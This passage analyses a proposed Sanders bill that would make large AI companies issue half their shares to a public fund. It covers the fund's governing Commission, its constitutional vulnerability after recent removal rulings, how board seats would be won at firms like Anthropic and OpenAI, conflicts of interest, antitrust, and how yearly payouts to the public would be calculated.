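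Under the domestic reading, the Cayman company would go untaxed even though all of its work happens in California. Congress could close this gap by applying the management test to every foreign AI company, whether or not it has acquired an American one.

### Would AI development move offshore?

The relocation rules and the companies' investments and staff in the United States make a mass departure of existing AI companies unlikely, though some would try to use the exception for foreign business. The economist Phillip Magness told The Center Square that the technology industry is "highly mobile" when he warned about offshoring, but this is only partly true of AI. The Congressional Research Service cites projections of close to $600 billion in American AI investment in 2026, and much of this money goes into data centers that cannot be moved overseas. An established company also has thousands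 of employees with homes and families in the United States.

The objection is much stronger for companies that don't exist yet. Suppose a founder expects to build a company worth $10 billion. If she incorporates in Delaware, the private owners keep $5 billion. If she incorporates abroad and the tax doesn't reach foreign companies, they keep the whole company, so they come out ahead as long as being foreign lowers its value by less than half. She might not have to move any work abroad. The United States would then lose the stake but keep the jobs, at least until Congress extended the tax to companies run from the United States. Founders would then have to move the work too to avoid the tax.

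The owners of an American AI company could also shift development abroad gradually by starting a separate foreign company and paying for the next model there. The relocation rules wouldn't apply unless the new company acquired substantially all of the old one's property. The American company would keep paying its taxes while becoming less important.

Chinese AI developers could gain on their American competitors under the bill even if no American company relocated. American companies would have to issue free shares to Sanders's fund whenever they raised money from investors, a cost that a Chinese developer selling $10 billion in new stock wouldn't have. R Street predicts that the bill would "hand China the lead" in AI, though government ownership alone wouldn't do that. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese government has invested in AI companies for more than a decade,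 often in return for a say in their decisions, and that Britain started a £500 million fund for AI companies in 2026. Unlike Sanders's fund, those governments pay for their stakes, which gives the companies more money to spend.

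## Who would run the fund?

Under the bill, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the Fund. The Commission would be part of the Treasury Department, but the Treasury secretary would not be in charge of it. Commissioners would serve five-year terms. The President could nominate only people from lists written by the Senate Majority Leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm the nominees. The table shows what the Senate text requires for each seat.

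| Seat | Required background | Who submits the list | Committee whose leaders they must consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | None | Majority Leader | None |
| Vice-chair | None | Speaker | None |
| Labor | Represents labor interests | Majority Leader | Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Fund management | Has managed a public pension fund, endowment or similar fund | Speaker | House Ways and Means |
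| AI | Has developed, deployed or governed AI systems | Majority Leader | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Privacy | Has worked in privacy and data protection | Speaker | House Judiciary |
| Public safety | Represents public safety or national security interests | Majority Leader | Senate Armed Services |

Only one of the seven seats would require experience managing a large fund, although Sanders's office expects this fund to be worth $7 trillion, more than three times as much as Norway's. The sponsor's summary says the AI seat is for "AI safety expertise", but the bill doesn't require any, so a manager who had launched a popular chatbot could fill it.

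### Would it be bipartisan?

The bill's text does less to ensure a bipartisan commission than its summary and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders suggest. The summary describes the commissioners as "bipartisan", and the office told the press that Congress would provide a "list of bipartisan names". Under the text, the Majority Leader would write four lists and the Speaker three, and both belong to the party that controls their chamber. When one party controls both chambers, as Republicans do in the current Congress, its leaders would write all seven lists.

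The minority party's only formal role would be consultation on five of the seats. The leader writing the list would have to consult the committee's chair and its ranking member, who is normally its most senior minority-party member. But the leader could ignore all of the ranking member's suggestions.

The bill also limits any one party to four commissioners. This is a stronger protection, but it doesn't guarantee the other major party a seat. Four Democrats and three independents who usually vote with Democrats, as Sanders does, would satisfy the limit. So would four Republicans and three empty seats. The lists would be most balanced when different parties controlled the House and Senate, because each party would then write at least three of the lists.

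### Conflicts of interest

Commissioners, their spouses and their dependents could not hold shares or any other financial interest in an applicable AI company. New commissioners would have to sell such holdings when they took office and put any other stock investments in a blind trust, where a trustee makes the decisions without telling the owner. The bill makes no exception for index funds, so on a strict reading, a commissioner would have to sell an S&P 500 fund held in a retirement account because the fund owns Nvidia shares. Ordinary federal ethics rules exempt diversified funds, and officials would probably try to read the bill the same way.

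Nobody could become a commissioner within two years of working for an AI company. Former commissioners would have to wait five years before they could work for one, accept pay from one or join its board. An OpenAI researcher who wanted to serve a full term would spend at least 12 years away from such companies: two before the term, five during it and five afterward. These rules would make it hard for a company to reward a friendly commissioner with a job, but would also deter many of the people who know the technology best. The AI seat would probably go to someone from a university, a nonprofit, the government or a small company.

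The employment rules leave a large gap because they cover AI companies but not the firms that invest in them. A former commissioner could go straight to work for a venture capital firm that owned a large stake in Anthropic. The bill's conflict rules also don't apply to the Commission's staff, who would be subject only to the ordinary ethics laws for federal employees.

Commissioners would have to stay out of decisions "uniquely affecting" a company that used to employ them, their spouse or a dependent. This duty appears to last for two years after their first appointment, though the bill's wording is hard to follow. A commissioner who left Nvidia three years before taking office couldn't help choose Nvidia's directors at first, but could vote on a policy for all chip makers. The clause covers only former employers, so it wouldn't apply to a commissioner whose husband works for Nvidia now.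 His salary might count as a prohibited financial interest, and general federal conflict law might also apply.

The bill is inconsistent about whether commissioners may serve on AI companies' boards. It bars them and their families from doing so, but later requires a yearly report on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board". That wording may be left over from an earlier draft in which commissioners would have joined the boards. The report was presumably meant to cover the Fund representatives the Commission designates.

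### Staff, pay and money

The chair would need no particular qualifications but would have more power than the other commissioners. The chair could hire and fire staff without following civil service rules, while the full Commission would vote only on the choice of executive director.

Commissioners would earn a daily rate based on a federal salary of just under $200,000 a year, or roughly $750 per day worked. Daily pay suggests a part-time job, which is surprising for people who would oversee half of every large AI company in the country. The pay rule applies to commissioners who aren't already federal officers or employees, which implies that some could be. For example, if the Speaker put a deputy Treasury secretary on a list, the bill wouldn't stop the President from nominating that official, who already works for him.

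Staff could earn slightly less than the commissioners' annual rate. Investment firms and AI companies pay several times as much for similar skills, so the Commission might struggle to recruit. It could borrow employees from other agencies for free.

The Commission would pay its costs from the Fund's assets and income, apparently without asking Congress for money each year. The bill doesn't cap these costs. Even 0.01 percent of a $7 trillion fund would be $700 million a year. But the Commission would start with no cash, so it would need dividends or a share sale to pay its first salaries.

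### How would it make decisions?

The bill doesn't say how many commissioners must take part in a decision or how many must agree. When a law leaves this out, courts usually require more than half of a body's members to be present and let a majority of those present decide. Under that rule, four commissioners could meet, and three of them could decide how to vote half the shares of every large AI company.

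The bill also doesn't stagger the commissioners' terms. If all seven took office in mid-2027 and nobody left early, their terms would end together in mid-2032, and their successors' terms would end in mid-2037. The President who took office in January 2029 would then choose all seven successors, and a one-term President who took office in January 2033 would choose none. The bill doesn't provide for commissioners to stay until their successors arrive, so the Commission could be empty while the Senate considered seven nominations.

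The Commission might also have no members when the first shares arrived. The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law. The President would have 30 days to nominate someone after receiving a list, but the congressional leaders would have no deadline for writing the lists, and Senate confirmation often takes months. The bill doesn't name anyone to manage the Fund in the meantime.

If the Commission had no members, AI companies might be unable to hold valid shareholder meetings. Under Delaware law, which governs most large American corporations, a valid meeting normally requires the holders of more than half of the voting shares to take part. If the Fund held exactly half and didn't take part, the meeting would fall just short of that requirement even if every private shareholder took part. Companies could avoid this by lowering the requirement in their bylaws to as little as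 one third, the minimum Delaware allows.

### Could the President fire the commissioners?

Under the bill, the President could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance (wrongdoing in office), not over disagreement with the commissioner's votes. But on 29 June, 11 days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down a restriction with the same wording.

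That case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), concerned the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of any of the three faults. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction for the same agency.

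The Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, and that officials who use it act on the President's behalf. He concluded that the President must be able to fire them at will, because otherwise voters couldn't hold the President responsible for what those officials did. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

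Sanders could argue that the ruling doesn't cover his Commission. Roberts held that the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. The Commission would vote shares, as any pension fund does, and would have none of those powers. Roberts also acknowledged that Congress can create bodies without executive power, and mentioned Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts, which both have charters from Congress.

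This argument would probably fail. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". The law would require companies to surrender shares, and the Commission would use them to pursue goals Congress had chosen, such as worker welfare and public safety. Georgetown has no comparable power over anyone else's business. Sanders also weakened the argument by placing the Commission inside the Treasury, which is part of the executive branch.

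Early American history doesn't offer much support either. The dissenting justices pointed to the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to buy back government debt. Like Sanders's Commission, it put a group of officials in charge of public money. But most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the President could fire at any time, and Roberts concluded that the President could also have removed the others from the commission.

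If a court found the removal clause invalid, it would probably strike only that clause and leave the Commission in place, as the Supreme Court has done with other agencies. An opponent could argue that Congress would never have created an "Independent" Commission that the President controlled. That would be hard to prove if Congress passed the bill unchanged after *Slaughter*, because members would have known the clause was likely to fail.

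A President could then fire the three commissioners from outside his party and keep the other four. He still couldn't appoint replacements without the Senate, but the remaining four would know they could lose their jobs over any vote. This would badly weaken Sanders's case that his plan is safer than a stake the President negotiates, because the President could influence half the votes in every large AI company instead of holding a few percent of some of them.

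### Can Congress write the lists?

A court might strike down the lists. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President nominates senior federal officers and appoints them with the Senate's consent. Congress can create an office and set qualifications for it, but can't choose who fills it. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission, the Supreme Court held that congressional leaders couldn't appoint officials who enforce federal law.

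Sanders's bill leaves the nomination to the President, so it doesn't go as far as the law in *Buckley*. But the President must choose from the lists, and the bill doesn't set a minimum length for them. If the Majority Leader submitted only one name, the President would have to nominate that person within 30 days.

The best defense of the lists is that qualifications also narrow the President's choice, and courts have long accepted such requirements. Requiring experience in privacy law rules out almost everyone in the country, but the President can still choose from thousands of people whom no member of Congress has picked.

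*Slaughter* doesn't settle the question, though parts of Roberts's opinion point against the lists. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's assurance that senators "cannot themselves choose" who fills an office, and wrote that Congress may not "saddle" a President with people he can't work with. He also cited Elena Kagan's 2001 observation, made before she joined the Court, that protecting an agency from the President tends to increase Congress's influence over it, which binding lists would do directly.

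In 2016, Congress used lists from its leaders to fill seats on the board that oversees Puerto Rico's finances. The Supreme Court upheld that board's appointments in 2020, but only because its members were mainly local officials, to whom the Appointments Clause doesn't apply. Sanders's commissioners would have national duties, so that reasoning wouldn't cover them. A safer model is the board that runs the retirement savings plan for federal employees. For two of its five seats, the President must consider recommendations from congressional leaders but doesn't have to follow them.

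### Is it like the Federal Reserve?

Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the Commission as "a bipartisan body modeled on the Federal Reserve" that would protect the Fund from political pressure. The Federal Reserve is the American central bank, and its Board of Governors also has seven members. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court described the main features that make the Federal Reserve independent.

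| | Federal Reserve Board | Sanders's Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 14 years, staggered | 5 years, not staggered |
| Selection | President nominates, Senate confirms | The same, but from lists by congressional leaders |
| Funding | Sets its own budget | Pays its costs from the Fund |
| Grounds for removal | "For cause" | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Is the limit on removal valid? | Yes, by five votes to four | Probably not |

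The Commission and the Federal Reserve are most alike in their funding, since neither would depend on Congress for a yearly budget, but their members' terms are very different. The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats with staggered 14-year terms, so one normally comes open every two years. A President who serves four years can therefore expect to fill two of them, unless other governors leave early, but might fill all seven seats on Sanders's Commission.

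As written, Sanders's bill would give the fund's commissioners at least as much protection from removal as the Federal Reserve's governors have. The *Cook* case began when Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud. She argued that "cause" covered little more than the faults named in laws like Sanders's bill. The Court found that definition too strict but said the President needed a substantial reason. It let Cook keep her job during the lawsuit because Trump hadn't given her proper notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Sanders's commissioners would be entitled to the same notice and chance to answer, but only if the limit on their removal was valid.

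The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protection because of a history that the Commission doesn't share. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept both largely free of presidential control so that politicians couldn't manipulate the currency. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between *Slaughter* and *Cook*.

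The early banks, which the government partly owned, don't give Sanders a precedent for protecting officials who vote the government's shares. Private shareholders chose all of the first bank's directors and 20 of the second bank's 25. The President appointed the other five and could remove them. This history does support keeping a bank's private directors independent of the President.

Congress couldn't safely solve the problem by giving the shares to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, Roberts cautioned that the ruling didn't allow Congress to give the central bank new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy (managing interest rates and the money supply).

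Voting rules would be a more promising way to limit the President's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree, although either rule could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. If every decision required five votes, the largest party could never act without at least one commissioner from outside it. If the President fired the other three commissioners, the four remaining allies would have too few votes to make any decision, including how to vote the fund's shares.

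## What could the Commission make companies do?

The Commission would have the powers of a very large shareholder, but it could not give an AI company orders. It would cast all of the Fund's votes and use them to put its own people, the Fund representatives, on each company's board. The U.S. Senate text requires it to seat as many representatives as the Fund's shares "entitle it to elect, appoint, or designate".

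Representatives must be "qualified individuals", which the bill doesn't define. The bill also has no rules on their pay or terms, and its conflict-of-interest rules for commissioners don't apply to them. If 200 companies owed the tax and each had nine directors, the Commission would need 800 representatives to fill even four seats on every board.

### Five goals in no order

The Commission must manage the Fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Representatives must advance the same goals on company boards. The bill doesn't rank or define these goals. "Worker welfare" could mean the pay of a company's own staff or the jobs of people its products might replace. "Financial solvency" is a low standard because it only requires a company to be able to pay its debts. The bill doesn't list a good return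 on investment as a goal. It also leaves out privacy, even though one commissioner must have experience in it.

The goals would often conflict. A company might have to choose between building a data center this year with gas turbines, which would employ 2,000 construction workers, and waiting three years for a connection to cleaner power. The first plan is better for worker welfare, but the second is better for environmental sustainability. The Commission must consult the Labor secretary on managing the Fund, but it doesn't have to follow the advice. Either choice would comply with the law, and a later Commission could reverse it.

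Slowing down AI is not among the goals either, although Sanders's office quoted him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". A representative who wanted to slow AI down would have to justify it by one of the five goals, most likely public safety.

### Putting the goals ahead of profit

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. A company director's two main fiduciary duties are care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty, which means putting the company and its shareholders ahead of other interests. A director chosen by one large investor still owes these duties to the company and all its shareholders.

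Courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision, so most directors can spend money on safety or staff without much legal risk. They run into legal trouble when they openly pursue something other than shareholders' interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defense at Craigslist, the classified-ads site, because the directors had adopted it to protect the site's community culture rather than its value to shareholders. Fund representatives would be in a worse legal position than those directors, since the law would require them to pursue other goals.

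The bill therefore makes advancing the five goals "a proper purpose" for a representative, even when it hurts the company or its other shareholders financially. This overrides state law, the company's charter, and the duties of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. Anthropic is one, and according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI. A Fund representative on its board could favor worker welfare without weighing it against the other two, but the remaining directors would still have to balance all three. The sponsor's summary lists the five goals but doesn't mention this clause.

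The clause also bars lawsuits against representatives, and challenges to board actions taken under the clause, "on the ground that it advanced those goals". American Action Forum reads this as protecting private directors who vote with the representatives. The text doesn't mention private directors, but that reading is probably right in practice, because a shareholder who sued them over such a vote would usually have to challenge the board's action.

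Despite the immunity, a shareholder could still sue a representative who took a bribe or approved a merger without reading the documents. But the goals are so broad that a representative could connect almost any decision to one of them, and a court would have to decide whether the stated goal was the real reason. Private investors would pay less for the shares because of this, which would lower the value of the Fund's half too.

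### What half the votes can do

Sanders's office and the sponsor's summary both emphasize that the Commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions. With half the votes, the Commission could always defeat a shareholder motion that needs a majority. Whether it could pass one on its own would depend on how many other shareholders took part.

The table shows how the default rules in Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia are incorporated, apply to a company with 200 votes. The Fund has 100 of them, and every private shareholder who votes opposes it.

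| Decision | What it takes to win | All 100 private votes cast | Only 80 private votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholder motion | More than half of the votes at the meeting | Fund loses | Fund wins with 100 of 180 |
| Merger or change to the charter | More than half of all 200 votes | Fund loses | Fund loses |
| Removing a director between elections | More than half of all 200 votes | Fund loses | Fund loses |
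| Electing directors | More votes than the rival candidate | Tie | Fund wins every seat |

The last row matters most because in that case the Fund could elect the whole board. Delaware companies elect directors by plurality unless they choose another rule, so the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. Shareholders vote separately for each seat. If the Fund ran nine candidates for nine seats, each would get 100 votes against 80 for a rival, and all nine would win. This could easily happen at a company with many small investors, because they often don't vote.

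Many companies require an unopposed candidate to win more votes for than against, but that rule usually doesn't apply when two people compete for a seat. Some companies elect only a third of their directors each year, so the Fund would need two annual meetings to win a majority. A few allow cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind a few candidates. Under that system, the Fund would win five of nine seats with 100 votes against 80.

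If private shareholders all voted for the same candidates, the vote would be tied. The existing directors would stay in office, and a Delaware court could appoint a custodian to resolve the deadlock.

None of these rules reliably produces the "equal representation on each company's board" that Sanders promised in his June speech. The bill would make that promise harder to keep by requiring the Commission to seek as many seats as it can. If it could win all nine, it couldn't leave four for private investors. The Fund could also end up with no seats if a company successfully argued that the Fund's shares "entitle" it only to seats it is certain to win, because half the votes don't guarantee any seat in a plurality election. Congress could keep Sanders's promise by giving the Fund the right to appoint half of each board.

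### Special shares at Anthropic and OpenAI

The two best-known AI developers both let a separate body choose most or all of their directors. At Anthropic, that body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

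Ordinary investors don't control the general vote either. A company that belongs to seven of Anthropic's co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes but no claim on profits. Holders of Class A, the ordinary voting stock, share the other 49.9 percent. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote the Class F share, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Selling more Class A stock wouldn't reduce the founders' percentage, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

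Under the bill, Anthropic would have to give the Treasury matching shares of every class. That would include a second Class F share, because the bill defines a corporation's equity interests as its "stock" and makes no exception, even for a share with no claim on profits. A company might object that such a share isn't really ownership, but the definition covers it. The 50.1 percent belongs to Class F as a whole, so the two holders would presumably split it. The table compares this with a reading that leaves Class F unmatched.

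| Holder | General votes now | After the tax, with Class F matched | After the tax, with Class F unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' company | 50.1% | 25.05% | 50.1% |
| Private Class A holders | 49.9% | 24.95% | 24.95% |
| The Fund | None | 50% | 24.95% |

The Fund would own half of Anthropic whether or not it had a matching Class F share. With the share, it would win all three general seats unless the founders and every private Class A holder voted together against it, but without the share, the founders could outvote it for every seat.

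The Fund would have even more power if the founders disagreed. When a majority of them cannot agree, their share generally votes in the same proportions as Class A, according to Popular AI. If the Fund and private investors took opposite sides, that rule would split the founders' 25.05 percent evenly and give the Fund about 62.5 percent of the vote.

The bill could also deadlock votes on the Trust's four board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Trust holds a single Class T share. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this class exists only for the Trust, but the bill overrides charter limits on issuing shares to the Treasury. A second Class T share would give the Trust and the Fund one vote each. Neither could then elect or remove any of these four directors without the other's consent, so the current ones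 could stay indefinitely.

The tax might also weaken an existing check on the Trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of voting stock, Class E. If the Fund held half of both Class E and Class F, the founders and employees would presumably need the Fund's support to overrule the Trust.

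At OpenAI, only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint directors, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticized the company's restructuring. Whether the Fund would share that power depends on its legal source. If the power comes with a class of stock, the Treasury would receive matching shares and could deadlock the Foundation. If the charter or another agreement gives the power to the Foundation by name, new shares wouldn't transfer any of it, and the Fund could own half of OpenAI without choosing any directors.

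The Commission would have to win board seats under each company's existing rules, because the bill doesn't override rules on who appoints directors. It does override a company's governing documents when they would prevent the company from issuing shares to the Treasury or would restrict a representative's goals. Bearer-Friend and Polcz are therefore too optimistic when they write that the plan "guarantees board seats for the fund".

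### Delaying a model release

Suppose a developer with nine directors is about to release a model that could help criminals break into hospital computers, and the Commission wants 60 more days of testing.

The Commission would first have to find out about the risk. Fund representatives would see confidential reports as directors, but the bill doesn't specify whether they could share them with the Commission. The bill also doesn't require representatives to follow the Commission's instructions. They would have to advance the five goals as they understood them. If a representative disagreed with the Commission, it could replace them only at the next board election or with other shareholders' help.

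The Commission couldn't use its shareholder votes to stop a product release. Under Delaware law, the board manages the company or supervises the executives who do. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and charter changes, but not normally on products, and a shareholder resolution to delay a release usually wouldn't be binding.

The representatives would therefore have to raise the matter on the board. With five of the nine seats, they could order the delay and replace a chief executive who refused, but with four they would need to persuade one private director. On an evenly divided board of eight, a tied vote would stop the release if the company required board approval for each one. If the chief executive could release models without that approval, a tied vote to delay would fail and the release would go ahead.

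If the company expected to earn $10 million a day from the model, it would postpone or lose $600 million in revenue during the 60-day delay. Private shareholders couldn't challenge the decision for putting public safety first.

A narrower power would do this job better. American Action Forum points to the "golden share" in U.S. Steel that the Trump administration obtained as a condition of the steelmaker's merger with Nippon Steel. Such a share lets a government veto specified decisions without owning half the company. OpenAI already has something similar. Its nonprofit can halt a model's release, and its directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Congress could give the Commission the same veto at every developer. The Commission could then stop a release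 without a board majority, but it would have less influence over wages, prices and energy use.

### One owner of many competitors

If one developer delayed its model for 60 days, a rival could release a similar one and take its customers. The Commission would therefore have a reason to seek the same delay at both companies, but the bill may forbid it. The bill bars the Commission from using its rights in competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct or "has the effect of coordinating" it. Release timing is part of how companies compete, and the ban has no exception for safety.

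A strict reading of this ban would therefore undermine one of the best arguments for a single public owner, that it could impose precautions no company would take alone. A looser reading might let the Commission apply the same safety standard to every company as long as it didn't set prices or divide up customers. But then the ban would do little to stop two half-owned rivals from slowing down together.

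American Action Forum objects that the companies would end up coordinating anyway, because every representative would have the same goals and vote in similar ways. The Fund's financial incentives also favor coordination. If the Fund owned half of each of two rival companies, a price cut by the first might raise that company's profit by $100 million and lower the second's by $150 million. Investors who owned only the first company would gain $50 million. The Fund would gain $50 million on one stake and lose $75 million on the other, a net loss of $25 million, even though customers would pay less. The Commission would have a duty to promote fair competition, but its own income and the public's payments would depend on the combined value of all the companies.

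Index-fund managers legally hold shares in most large competitors, so American Action Forum overstates the legal problem when it calls common ownership "generally illegal". Federal antitrust law does ban acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. Section 8 of the Clayton Act also generally prohibits the same person from serving as a director of two competing corporations, so the Commission would need different representatives for OpenAI and Anthropic. Antitrust agencies have argued that a private investor can break this rule even by placing two different people on rival boards. That theory probably wouldn't apply to the Commission, because the Supreme Court has held that the federal government isn't a "person" under the antitrust laws.

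American Action Forum is right that the bill's own ban would be hard to enforce. The ban names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. It applies to how the Commission uses its votes and governance rights, but it may not apply to the Commission's representatives once they are on a board. Representatives on two companies' boards could each vote to raise prices without any instruction from the Commission. Antitrust law would still prohibit the companies from agreeing on prices, but similar decisions made without an agreement are usually legal.

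### An owner that also makes the rules

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government couldn't treat AI companies neutrally if it owned part of them. As Leddy reports, he points out that the government also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. The Commission wouldn't do any of these things, but after the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling, the President could probably control both the Commission and most of the agencies that do.

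R Street thinks the danger is that the government would regulate too little. A President who had promised voters a yearly payment would want AI companies to perform well, especially before an election, and might push them to take risks. A safety rule that reduced the value of every company in the Fund by 10 percent would eventually cut the estimated $1,000 payment by about $100, and opponents would use that to argue against the rule.

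The government already has some of this conflict because it taxes corporate profits, but owning half of a profitable company would almost triple its claim on the company's earnings. Taxing profits hasn't stopped it from regulating banks or drug companies, but no President has had to send voters a check that depended on those companies' share prices.

American Action Forum warns that companies could use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, or to gain an advantage in federal contracting. Suppliers might then worry less about offering the best product than about having "the best relationship with the White House". Start-ups with less than $200 million in AI receipts would be most at risk, since they would have no government director.

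Sanders answers that somebody will make these decisions, and that today a handful of very rich people do. By controlling voting shares, he told reporters, Americans could "prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives", Roll Call reported. Anthropic's share structure supports his description, because four founders can control a majority of the general vote, so investors who buy its stock can't outvote them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that a stake without votes, which they expect from a voluntary deal, would give the public money but no say in what the companies do. They also argue that companies already face government pressure, and cite executive branch directives that forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. They think a law with fixed procedures would be more predictable than such pressure.

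This is a good argument against leaving AI companies entirely to their founders, but the Commission would give the public only very indirect control. Voters choose a President and Congress, who choose the commissioners. The commissioners then choose board representatives, who may be outvoted. The bill doesn't require the Commission to hold hearings or ask the public's opinion before it votes.

Congress could also pass a law requiring 60 days of testing. It would apply to every developer, whatever its share structure, and wouldn't raise the coordination problem. But representatives would be better able to handle problems Congress couldn't anticipate, because they would see a company's plans early and could respond within days.

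### What the public would see

The Commission would have to publish a complete, machine-readable record of its shareholder votes at least every three months, showing each matter and how it voted. American mutual funds file their voting reports once a year. The Commission wouldn't have to explain its votes or announce them in advance, so the public could object only afterward.

The bill requires a yearly report on what happens inside boardrooms, but read literally, that report would always be empty. It covers only commissioners who serve on AI companies' boards, and the bill bars commissioners from serving on them. If the Commission elected five directors at a developer and they voted to delay a model, the public would learn about the election but not the vote. Congress could fix this by replacing "commissioner" with "representative".

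Even a corrected report would leave out a lot. The bill exempts anything that other laws prohibit the Commission from disclosing. It also exempts material nonpublic information, meaning facts that investors don't yet know and that could affect a company's share price. A secret delay to a major product would often qualify. Once the company announced the delay, that exemption would no longer apply to it, but the bill doesn't require the Commission to add the omitted information to an earlier report.

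## How would money reach the public?

Congress would have to pass a spending law before any of the Fund's money reached the public. The U.S. Senate text sets the yearly amount at 5 percent of the Fund's average market value, minus the reasonable costs of running it. But this amount is only "authorized to be appropriated". An authorization permits spending, but the money isn't available until Congress appropriates it, and Congress often appropriates less than it has authorized. Social Security is different because a permanent law pays its benefits without a yearly vote. The sponsor's summary says the Fund "will distribute" the 5 percent and doesn't mention a vote.

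The average is based on the Fund's value on the last day of each month of the federal fiscal year, which runs from October to September. If the Fund were worth $8 trillion at the first six month-ends and $6 trillion at the other six, the average would be $7 trillion, and Congress could spend 5 percent of that, or $350 billion. Congress couldn't know the exact amount until 30 September, so it would have to work from an estimate or appropriate a percentage. Months before the Fund owned anything don't count. If its first shares arrived in July, Congress could therefore spend a full year's 5 percent by the end of September, when the Fund would have received at most one quarter of dividends.

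Congress could use the Fund's money for direct payments and for a decent standard of living, including health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. The bill sets no minimum for any of these, so Congress could spend everything on housing and make no direct payments. Congress could also, for example, put $100 billion into health care and cut the existing health budget by the same amount, which would reduce the deficit but wouldn't buy more health care.

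The bill also lets Congress decide who would qualify for a payment. The text refers to both "the American people" and every man, woman and child "in the United States", which are different groups. It doesn't specify whether parents would collect their children's payments or whether recipients would owe income tax on the payments, as Alaskans do on their state's dividend.

### The $1,000 estimate

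Senator Sanders's office estimates that the Fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of some 342 million people. Columbia Gorge News calculated $1,045, which implies a population of about 335 million. Reason's headline refers to a payment of $1,000 a month, which would cost $4.1 trillion a year and use up the Fund in less than two years.

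The estimate assumes that Congress would spend the whole amount on equal checks. If half went to health care and housing, each person would get about $510. If the whole amount went only to adults, each would get about $1,300.

The $7 trillion figure is harder to check, because neither the press release nor the sponsor's summary lists the companies or explains the calculation. The Fund would own half of each company, so the covered businesses would have to be worth about $14 trillion. That total is plausible, since Nvidia alone passed $5 trillion in October 2025 and a June report by the Associated Press in Newsday (2026) put Anthropic's latest valuation at $965 billion. Much of the remaining value depends on how Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta would separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Every $1 trillion moved from the AI side to the non-AI side would shrink the Fund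 by $500 billion and the yearly payment by about $73.

The estimate also uses valuations from before the bill. Reason argues that the bill would probably make the companies less valuable. Investors would pay less for a company if they expected its new directors to put other goals ahead of profit or expected it to have trouble raising money. Dilution alone wouldn't lower a company's total value, since it only divides the same company among more shares. If the covered businesses lost a fifth of their value, the Fund would start at $5.6 trillion and the payment would be about $820.

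### Shares without a market price

Shares that trade on a stock exchange would count toward the Fund's value at their market price. The Treasury secretary would value all other shares using the latest transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and would have to update that valuation at least once a year.

Yearly updates could leave some values badly out of date. Suppose investors buy shares in a private AI company in January at a price that values it at $100 billion, and AI stocks fall by half in March. The Treasury could keep counting the Fund's stake at $50 billion until the following January, although it might be worth only $25 billion. Congress could then authorize $2.5 billion based on that stake, rather than $1.25 billion.

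Even a recent transaction price can be misleading. Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which often entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. The Fund would hold a mix of preferred and common shares, so valuing them all at the preferred price would overstate their value.

The President can fire the Treasury secretary, and a President who wanted larger checks before an election would benefit from generous appraisals. If private companies made up $2 trillion of the Fund, raising their values by 10 percent would add $10 billion to the amount Congress could spend without adding any cash to the Fund.

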